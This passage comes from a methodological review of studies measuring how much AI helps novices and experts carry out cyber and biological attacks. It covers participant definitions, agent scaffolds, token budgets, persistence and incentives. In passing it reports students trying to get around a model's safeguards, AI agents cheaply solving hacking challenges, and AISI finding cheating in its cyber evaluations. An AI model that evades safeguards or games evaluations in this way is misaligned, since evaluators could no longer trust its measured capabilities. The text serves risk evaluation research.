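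Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (about 16 people, or a fifth of the treatment arm) needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, so the trial measured uplift from the models with their safeguards on. The models' full capabilities might have given more uplift. The safeguards could also have affected the tiers differently, because a technical participant can more easily continue without the AI, while a novice refused at the first step may have no other source of help.

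### Meta's earlier before-and-after study

An earlier Meta study with a weaker design found a similar pattern. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

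With AI, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed every phase, with or without AI.

Every participant worked for an hour without the AI and then an hour with it, so any benefit from practice is counted as uplift. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is especially serious when comparing skill levels, because beginners learn more from their first hour than professionals do. If practice alone let non-experts complete 20% more phases and did nothing for experts, a useless AI would have appeared to narrow the gap between them nearly as much. Randomizing which hour each participant had the AI would have let the researchers separate the effect of the AI from the effect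 of practice.

Other features of the study could have hidden some benefit. The hour with AI sometimes ran into participants' meetings, which put them under more time pressure. Some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. The experts had mixed opinions of the model's help, and one found it good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits. This is what we would expect from the first mechanism, since the experts presumably already knew the possible next steps.

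### OpenAI's biology study of January 2024

A well-known early study appeared to show the opposite, with larger gains for experts. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

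All 100 participants received training in language models, which covered good practice and common failures. They then completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Sessions lasted up to five hours, but the median participant needed about three, and only two ran out of time. Experts graded the answers without knowing which participants had used AI.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
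|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects.

The experts also used a different model. For security reasons, OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, and monitored them in person at a secure site. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

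Expertise and model version therefore varied together, so model version confounds comparisons between experts and students. It does not bias the estimate within either group, because OpenAI compared experts with other experts and students with other students. The 0.88 is a fair estimate of what the research model added for experts, and the 0.25 is a fair estimate of what the standard model added for students. The gap of 0.63 between them could reflect expertise, model version or both.

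If the students had used the research model and gained an extra 0.63 points, their total gain would have been 0.88, the same as the experts', and expertise would have made no difference. If they had gained an extra point, their total gain would have been 1.25 and the study would have shown skill-levelling. OpenAI could have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of the model by giving some experts the standard model or some students the research model, though the second option would have given less thoroughly vetted people a model without safeguards.

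Refusals probably don't explain the whole gap. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. If those conversations gave the students no benefit and the others were unaffected, eliminating the refusals and errors would raise the students' gain only from 0.25 to about 0.28. But students may also have avoided asking questions they expected the model to refuse. The research version also gave longer lists, more numbers and more references, some of which it had made up.

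Skill with AI may have favoured the students. About half of them used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out. The study therefore compared experts with students who had more practice with language models but used a more restricted one.

OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. The data contain hints of both mechanisms. On two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts without it. In a small sample of conversations, the experts asked more detailed questions, as you would expect if knowing the subject helps people use the tool.

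### RAND's biology exercise of January 2024

RAND studied teams instead of individuals in an exercise that used models from the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe 15 groups of three people who played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each group had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

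Twelve of the groups had a standard mix of skills. RAND aimed for one strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with experience of language models. In each of the four scenarios, one standard group had only the internet, and two also had a language model, each a different one. All the groups received a two-page introduction to AI assistants. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale, and RAND combined their scores into a single measure of viability.

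The other three groups had less balanced backgrounds, and all worked on the third scenario with a language model.

| Groups | Experience | AI access | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard | Mixed | None | 3.52 on average |
| 8 standard | Mixed | Model A or B | 3.30 on average |
| 1 operational | Operations, with little biology or AI | Model A | 2.12 |
| 1 operational | Operations, with little biology or AI | Model B | 1.25 |
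| 1 AI specialist | Extensive AI, without biology or operations | Model B | 5.24 |

Among the standard groups, those with AI scored 0.22 points lower than those without, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published scores, runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This makes a very large benefit unlikely for groups like these using 2023 models, but a modest one remains possible. Some groups also got little help from the AI because model A refused many detailed questions.

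The 5.24 was the highest of all 15 scores, but it is weak evidence that skill with AI matters more than knowledge of biology. That group worked later than the others, and only four experts graded its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same reduction, its plan would have scored about 4.7 at most and come second. Mouton and colleagues also concluded from the chat logs and interviews that the group did well mainly because its members read the academic literature carefully, and that their skill with language models contributed little.

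RAND had no internet-only groups with the same backgrounds as the operational or AI specialist groups, so we can't calculate uplift for either. The operational groups scored well below the standard internet-only group, which scored 3.57 on the same scenario. This could mean that AI didn't make up for their lack of biology expertise, but they might have scored even lower without AI.

The exercise shows that results can vary greatly between groups. On the third scenario, three groups using model B scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a spread of about four points, compared with an average difference of 0.22 between standard groups with and without AI. Mouton and colleagues reasonably concluded that a group's composition seemed to matter more than its access to AI. But there was only one group of each kind, so nobody can tell how much of the spread came from expertise rather than from the particular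 people in each group.

If groups varied as much as RAND's standard groups did, researchers would need about 42 groups in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect. That would take about 250 people in total, each working for up to 80 hours. Walsh (2024), in an article on the limitations of such studies, quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but fifteen groups are too few to support a conclusion that strong.

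### Who counts as a novice

These studies are harder to compare because "novice" covers different levels of expertise. The novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had almost no relevant laboratory experience, while many of Zhang and colleagues' novices had science or engineering backgrounds. The inexperienced attackers in Meta's study were technical staff at a large software company.

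The label "novice" can be used even more loosely. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one novice, herself one of the researchers, as she used an AI system to attempt hacking challenges over almost a year. She had no hacking experience, but she was a computer science student who had worked for about six years in operating and engineering computer systems and had taken one university course in cybersecurity. Schachner and Wachter sensibly describe her at one point as "novice-but-skilled". Her results are weak evidence of how someone who has never used a command line would perform.

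The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the "technical non-experts" in its cyber tests as novices with some technical expertise but limited knowledge of cybersecurity, such as data analysts. RAND might well have placed a data analyst in the technical tier of its trial instead of the novice tier, so AISI's novices and RAND's may be different kinds of people.

| Study or test | Label | Actual background |
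|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novice | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| OpenAI | Student | At least one university biology course, median age 25 |
| Wan and colleagues | Novice | Technical staff without security expertise |
| Schachner and Wachter | Novice | Computer science student with about six years of systems work |
| AISI | Technical non-expert | Some technical expertise, such as a data analyst's |

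Differences in expertise can change the result a great deal. If AI triples the odds of success, people who would succeed 1% of the time without it gain 2 percentage points, those who would succeed 10% of the time gain 15, and those who would succeed 30% of the time gain 26. Researchers could reasonably call any of these people novices. The control arm's success rate is therefore more informative than the label "novice", because it shows how capable the participants were at the task being tested.

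Some definitions of uplift also limit who can receive it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes real uplift as enabling a "naïve actor" to perform a complex task competently. By that definition, a competent biologist who becomes twice as fast has received no uplift. The definition suits studies of whether AI creates new attackers, but not studies of whether it makes existing attackers more dangerous.

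Data on real attackers suggest that both low-skilled and highly skilled users deserve attention. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users employed about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The small gap may mean that AI narrows differences in skill, but Anthropic has no comparable figures for the same people without AI, and a count of techniques doesn't show whether any of them worked. According to IT-Online, Anthropic also found that the highest-risk users concentrated their requests on more demanding techniques, such as those that attackers use once they are inside a network. A study that gives everyone the same easy challenge would miss that difference.

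## Toolkits that take time to learn, and agents that need less skill

The skill participants need also depends on their toolkit, which is the models, software and connecting code they are allowed to use. A large toolkit can eventually help people more than a simple chatbot but still look useless in a short study, because participants spend most of their time learning how it works.

### Learning costs and the hour cap

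Let L be the learning cost, the hours a person needs before a tool starts to repay its use. Let r be the progress they make in each hour after that, and H the hour cap. Their total progress is

r × (H − L),

or zero if the cap is shorter than the learning cost.

To take an example with made-up numbers, suppose people using a chat interface spend an hour learning it and then make one unit of progress an hour (L = 1, r = 1). People using a larger toolkit spend 15 hours learning it and then make 1.6 units an hour (L = 15, r = 1.6). People without AI make 0.8 units an hour from the start.

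| Hour cap | No AI | Chat interface | Larger toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 38 | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| 80 | 64 | 79 | 104 |
| 156 | 125 | 155 | 226 |

Chat users and toolkit users make equal progress when H − 1 = 1.6 × (H − 15), at a cap of about 38 hours. With a 13-hour cap, toolkit users make no progress, so they end up behind people without AI. With an 80-hour cap, they make about 32% more progress than chat users, and this lead approaches 60% as the cap increases.

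In practice, participants who found the toolkit difficult would probably go back to the chat interface. A 13-hour study would then find about the same uplift from the toolkit as from a chatbot, and the organisers might wrongly conclude that the extra tools add nothing. The formula also underestimates how much people get done in the early hours, since they often do some work while they learn.

Help with setup lowers L, the time needed to learn the toolkit. If the organisers cut L from 15 hours to 5 by installing the software and creating the accounts, the break-even point falls from 38 hours to about 12. A teammate who already knows the toolkit can have the same effect. If participants learn the toolkit before the measured task, that time doesn't count towards the cap, so the toolkit would be 60% ahead from the first hour. A lone attacker may get none of this help, but isn't limited to 13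 hours.

### Working with several models

Combinations of models can do more than single models. To benefit, a user has to choose among the models, pass work between them and resolve conflicts between their outputs.

Suppose one model answers 80% of programming questions correctly and 40% of questions about published research, while another does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, either model alone scores 60%. A user who always picks the right model scores 80%, one who picks at random scores 60%, and one who always picks the wrong model scores 40%.

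Passing work between models is harder than it looks because the second model has only the information the user gives it. If each hand-off has a 10% chance of losing an essential fact, a project with five hand-offs has only a 59% chance of keeping every essential fact.

When models disagreed, many of the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study were unsure which one to believe. Someone who knows the subject can settle such disagreements more easily.

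Software can take over much of this work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network, with the university's permission. One version of the researchers' own agent used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors. The software handed out tasks and checked findings before submitting them. This version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

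The version that combined five supervisor models scored 95 points, compared with 53 for a version that used only GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the models. GPT-5 was not among the five supervisors, so the comparison can't show how much combining them helped.

### RAND's agents and the earlier null result

An agent like this consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps. A person using a chatbot on a hacking challenge must decide what to ask, run the suggested commands and report the results. An agent can do most of this itself.

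Sperisen and colleagues at RAND gave the challenges from RAND's cyberattack trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Almost nobody in the trial had completed the harder of these challenges in eight hours with a chatbot. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The agents needed little human help. RAND's researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and intervened only to work around processes that had hung. A user would also need to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge some non-technical people may find daunting. They think this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

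They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. The earlier null result applies to people using 2025 models as chatbots, so a developer shouldn't use it to judge the risk from a current agent.

The conclusion about novices is still an inference, because RAND's own researchers ran the agents. They knew the challenges had solutions and may have been better than novices at noticing when a process had hung. Suppose the agent always succeeds when someone runs it properly, and nobody succeeds otherwise. If 90% of novices can run it properly, uplift is 90 percentage points, but if only 40% can, it is 40 points. A new trial on these challenges would mostly measure how many people could run the agent properly.

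Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They see this as a security concern, because attackers could exploit partly repaired systems more cheaply. It can also distort comparisons between models, because a later model may get credit for an earlier one's work unless researchers reset the machines between runs.

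RAND's comparison changed the models, added a scaffold and removed the participants, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

### People and agents in a live competition

A live hacking competition provides a better comparison because people and agents used the same models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 entrants, most of them undergraduates. The competition lasted 24 hours and had 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Participants watched a two-minute video and then used one chat assistant that gave them access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also tested four agent scaffolds with each of the three models.

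The best agent scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $96 in model use. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, equal to third place. The worst combination of scaffold and model scored 300.

The chat logs show a possible reason why people got less out of the same models. Participants most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. A scaffold runs commands and returns the output automatically, so participants were doing its job by hand. The expert who reviewed the logs thought they rarely assessed the steps critically.

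In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for those with less. Most participants who knew little about hacking competitions but had a lot of AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores. The researchers interpret this to mean that AI expertise partly makes up for missing subject expertise. However, they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the experienced users had also practised solving security challenges.

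The comparison somewhat favored the agents over the human participants. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time. The developers of the winning agent ran it themselves, and Claude Code's score comes from the best of six sets of instructions that the researchers wrote. Some of the agents' success therefore reflects the skill of the people who prepared them.

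How agents rank against people can also depend on how long a study or competition lasts. Anthropic entered Claude in a competition in June 2025. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

### Newer models or better scaffolds

Tang and colleagues' results also help separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each agent solved.

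| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Average success rates ranged from 15% with the worst model to 49% with the best, and from 12% with the worst scaffold to 49% with the best. These averages don't clearly support Tang and colleagues' claim that model capability is the dominant bottleneck.

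The effect of the model also depends on the scaffold. Haiku in the Cybench scaffold solved one challenge. Switching to Sonnet added two, switching to the proprietary scaffold added two, and making both changes added 11. Seven of those 11 appeared only with both changes, so no single figure describes how much of the improvement is due to the model.

Other evidence shows large gains from newer models. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

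The effect of the scaffold varies much more between studies. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53 points in Lin and colleagues' scaffold, 39 in OpenAI's Codex and 19 in an older research scaffold. Codex scored lower partly because it stopped after less than 20 minutes, while the researchers' agent worked for the full ten hours they scored. On a set of simpler hacking exercises, their scaffold did only slightly better than the older one (48.6% against 45.9%), and they attribute the difference to chance.

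Results from programming tests are just as inconsistent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites an example of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falling from 68% to 34% when only the scaffold changed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that scores on one programming benchmark differed between scaffolds by 20 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by about 4 with the Opus 4 and 4.5 models.

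A likely explanation is that the scaffold matters most on tasks that are difficult but possible for the model. A model fails at tasks that are too hard for it in any scaffold, and can do easy ones in almost all of them. Even when the scaffold doesn't affect the score, it can affect how many tokens the model uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

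These tests only compare agents with each other, so a small difference between scaffolds doesn't mean that RAND's participants would have done nearly as well with Opus 4.6 in a chat window. To find out, researchers would need to give some participants Opus 4.6 as a chatbot and others the same model as an agent. They could also run the 2025 models in Claude Code to see how much of the agents' success came from the newer models.

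### Tokens and money instead of hours

The hour cap limits how much people can try when they do the work themselves. An agent can try a lot in an hour, so the number of tokens it may use, and therefore the money available, often matters more than the hour cap.

AISI's 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports that a larger token budget can make the same model look several times as capable. AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. No model could finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

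Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI's figures imply that an agent needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many for a task that takes a person twice as long. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can create a floor effect, much as a short time limit does for people.

Many attackers can afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures. Some versions of Lin and colleagues' agent cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

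On the simulated networks, AISI found that raising an agent's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. By contrast, a novice with a chatbot may not know how to use an extra eight hours.

An hour cap therefore no longer determines how much AI help participants get. Suppose each run of an agent costs $10 and has an independent 5% chance of success. A participant who spends $200 on 20 runs in one afternoon has a 64% chance of at least one success. Real runs are less independent, since a model that lacks a necessary ability will fail every time, but two studies with the same hour cap could still get very different results because one had a larger budget.

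Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In this example it is $200. It tends to be high when the token budget is so small that almost every attempt fails. It tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

Larger inference budgets help some tasks much more than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that going beyond the usual budgets added about 12 percentage points on both a set of hard mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, but about one point or less on two programming benchmarks and a medical one. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, but only 8 when they didn't. A hacker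 can often see at once whether an attack has worked, while a biologist may have to wait days or weeks to find out whether an experiment has, so results from cyber tasks may overstate what a larger budget would achieve in biology.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that results from large budgets apply to well-resourced actors and results from small budgets to people with less money. A developer concerned about both should test several budgets. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) similarly argues that a raw score is adequate only if a larger budget would barely change it. Researchers also need to review what the agents did, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

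### Skills that still matter with agents

Agents reduce the need to write detailed prompts and carry out each step, but a person still has to choose a goal and notice when the work has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

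Knowledge of the task mattered more than a programming background. Sessions by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. People in software jobs succeeded about 30% of the time, and people in other jobs about 26%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users.

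These figures are only suggestive because Claude rated both the users' expertise and the sessions' success from the same transcripts. A user checking a working program may look more expert than one struggling with a broken one. Anthropic compared sessions that involved similar kinds of work and had similar estimated value, but users still chose their own tasks, and experts may have chosen more suitable ones.

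Tests of agents on security tasks also suggest that direction helps. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that agents handled directed tasks well in ten laboratory challenges but were less effective and more expensive with less direction.

In the live competition, the developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints. It then solved two of them, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700, enough for first place. On one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment didn't have. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the program's code instead, supplied a file it couldn't download and suggested that it search more of the code. Tang and colleagues present this as evidence for combining people with agents. But the extra attempts may account for some of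 the gain, and the helpers were experts who knew the agent well. A novice might not have recognised that it was stuck.

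## Recruiting and paying participants to stand in for motivated adversaries

Participants with a good toolkit and weeks of practice may still give up much sooner than a real attacker would. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, so they have to decide which of an attacker's characteristics matter most and recruit people who share them. They also can't ask anyone to carry out a real attack. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, lists the ethical limits on "live-fire" trials among the main difficulties of studying malicious tasks.

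The people standing in for adversaries are usually students, the organisers' staff or hired professionals. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of participants were undergraduates. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* warned that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know much more about the subject.

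### How stand-ins differ from attackers

An attacker may have months or years. Extra time can raise or lower uplift, depending on whether the control arm is mostly failing or succeeding when the study stops.

An attacker's spending can also make a study understate or overstate uplift. An attacker who buys a larger token budget gets more from the AI than participants do, so the study understates uplift. An attacker who hires a scientist could do more without AI, so the study overstates uplift. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so their results don't include any help AI might give with finding premises or obtaining materials.

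A group of attackers might include one member who is good with AI and another who knows the subject. The first would raise the group's uplift, and the second might lower it by making the group more capable without AI. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, and the organisers blocked email, messaging and posting on forums. A real novice could ask strangers for help. If participants in both arms could too, the control arm would probably gain more, because the treatment arm can already ask an AI, and uplift would shrink. The ban made it easier to isolate the effect of AI, but researchers could still isolate it if they allowed forums and messages in both arms and banned only AI in the control arm. They would then have to watch for strangers who got their answers from a chatbot.

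Unlike participants, attackers need secrecy. This makes a chatbot more valuable to them because asking a person for help is risky, but using the chatbot is also risky because a company may be monitoring it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Weak motivation can exaggerate uplift on written tasks, because bored participants with AI can do fairly well by copying its answer, an option those without AI don't have. On practical tasks, participants have to keep asking questions and check what they are told, so boredom is more likely to keep them from using the AI well and make uplift look too small.

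### What persistence does to the numbers

Willingness to fail repeatedly has an effect that is easier to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure makes the person quit with probability g. A person either succeeds at once or fails, carries on and is back where they started. If S is the chance of eventual success, then

S = q + (1 − q)(1 − g)S,

which gives

S = q / (q + (1 − q)g).

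The table shows what happens if AI doubles q from 5% to 10%.

| Chance of quitting after a failure | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Average attempts without AI | Average attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 8.7 points | 1.91 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 34.5% | 52.6% | 18.1 points | 1.53 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 84.0% | 91.7% | 7.7 points | 1.09 | 16.8 | 9.2 |

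AI nearly doubles the success rate of people who quit easily, but more than four in five of them still fail. It raises the success rate of the most dedicated people by only 9%, but more than nine in ten of them succeed. A study with poorly motivated participants can therefore overstate AI's relative effect on motivated adversaries while understating how often they would succeed. AI mainly helps dedicated people by roughly halving the number of attempts they need, which saves them money and leaves fewer chances to be caught.

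The pipetting results in the laboratory trial look like the bottom row. Most people in both arms eventually succeeded, but those with AI typically needed fewer attempts.

The odds ratio is 2.1 in every row because the odds of success are q / ((1 − q)g), and g cancels out when researchers divide one arm's odds by the other's. The odds ratio therefore doesn't depend on how persistent the volunteers were, which is a good reason to report it alongside the success rates. But g cancels out only if AI leaves it unchanged and the study doesn't end before people have finished trying.

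AI may well change how likely people are to quit after a failed attempt. In RAND's cyberattack trial, Aguirre and colleagues thought AI helped novices early on partly by motivating them to continue. If AI leaves the chance of success per attempt at 5% but halves the chance of quitting after each failure from 50% to 25%, the overall success rate rises from 9.5% to 17.4%, almost as much as if AI had doubled the chance of success per attempt. Researchers can distinguish these effects by counting attempts, since people would average 3.5 attempts if AI halved the chance of quitting and 1.8 if it doubled the chance of success.

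The results are different for very hard tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 0.01% to 0.1%. For people with a 50% chance of quitting after each failure, the chance of eventually succeeding rises from 0.02% to 0.2%, a change too small for any affordable study to detect. For people with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure, it rises from 1% to 9%. Both increases are roughly tenfold, but a study of easily discouraged volunteers would probably record no successes.

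The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. People learn from their failures, so persistence helps more than the formula implies. But they may also lack something essential and fail the same way every time, in which case persistence doesn't help.

### The Los Alamos pilot

If volunteers give up sooner than attackers, researchers might compensate by recruiting more volunteers. Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory propose a rule of this kind in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which also describes their small pilot study.

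The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode. The other five could use only the internet. Each person had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Participants worked separately, under observation, and had up to two attempts.

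| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

AI appears to triple the success rate on first attempts, but the ratio falls to 1.33 after two attempts. The persistence formula predicts a fall, but ten people are far too few to confirm it. Even if AI had no effect, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would be in the treatment arm about 26% of the time by chance.

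Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt, and gave people brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers watch more people try the later steps. But in the control arm, experts may have supplied some of the help AI would have given, which would make uplift look smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to separate the two arms well. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

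One proposed rule is that the treatment group should have about 1/g people, where g is the chance that the attacker would stop trying to use the AI after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, in order to catch uplift that occurs only about 1% of the time.

The rule makes some sense, because a person with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would fail about 100 times on average before quitting, so 100 volunteers making one attempt each are a rough substitute. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the volunteers have a 63% chance of at least one success, and the dedicated person has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding. The substitute is imperfect because a person who has already failed 99 times has presumably learned something, while the volunteers are all beginners.

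A single success in the treatment arm also isn't evidence of uplift unless the control arm does worse. If the true success rates were 3% with AI and 1% without it, researchers would need roughly 770 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their studies can't detect such differences. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense, and that researchers should describe in detail how people succeed and fail. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05, and treats small samples as a threat to a study's conclusions.

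Detailed descriptions of what participants did are useful for finding where a safeguard might stop someone, but they are weak evidence that a model adds little risk, because a study with ten participants, or even 100, could easily miss an effect that matters.

### Paying people to try hard

The practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that incentives could have a "dramatic effect" on performance, and suggested a suitable hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies of how people make decisions with AI, found that 47 of 88 papers mentioned both base pay and a bonus. The amounts can be tiny, such as $1 for taking part and $2 to motivate performance, so we can learn little from them about what would keep someone going through weeks of failure.

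Hourly pay helps keep people in a study. Hong and colleagues used it, and most of their participants attended nearly every session. But it pays participants the same whether or not they solve the problem. One objection to the trial is that it didn't reproduce the determination of someone who wants to kill many people, and that a large bonus for success would have come closer.

This objection to hourly pay is reasonable, but it may not apply to the trial, because Hong and colleagues also paid "a bonus upon completion of the protocol". They don't say how large the bonus was, or whether participants earned it by succeeding at the tasks or by staying until the end. If they earned it by staying, the objection still applies.

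A bonus for final success does little to motivate participants who are unlikely to succeed. If the bonus is $1,000, a participant with a 5% chance of finishing can expect to gain $50 from it, while one whose chance doubles to 10% with AI can expect $100. The bonus then motivates the treatment arm more than the control arm, and some of the measured uplift comes from extra effort. AI might encourage a real attacker in the same way, so counting this effort as uplift isn't necessarily a mistake, but the effect differs from the AI giving better help.

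Milestone bonuses give people something they can realistically win. GrammaTech's *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released*, a recruitment notice from a software security company, offers a baseline of $150 plus $5 to $75 for each objective completed, with each objective taking 30 to 60 minutes. But participants may aim for the milestones instead of the final goal. If the last step pays badly compared with the earlier ones, a sensible participant will stop before the end, and the results will show plenty of partial progress but few completed tasks.

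Competitions pay only the best few, which can make the leaders work very hard but gives people who fall behind little reason to continue. If both arms compete for the same prize, participants without AI may expect to lose and give up early, which would inflate the measured uplift. Separate prizes for each arm avoid this problem.

A shared bonus encourages teammates to divide the work and help one another, as members of a real group would, though some may leave the work to others. Using teams also means that 150 people in groups of three provide only 50 independent results. Researchers then have to randomise whole teams, following the advice in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* to match the unit of randomisation to how participants affect one another.

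Rewarding participants for success also gives them a reason to cheat. The control arm has the most to gain, because the obvious way to cheat is to use a chatbot, which the treatment arm already has. If true uplift is 12 points, and a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit, the measured uplift will be 9 points. Participants in the treatment arm may also tell people they know in the control arm what the AI told them, which would also lower the measured uplift.

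Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms and supplied the computers. Few control participants admitted to using AI, but a large bonus would have given people more reason to cheat and to hide it.

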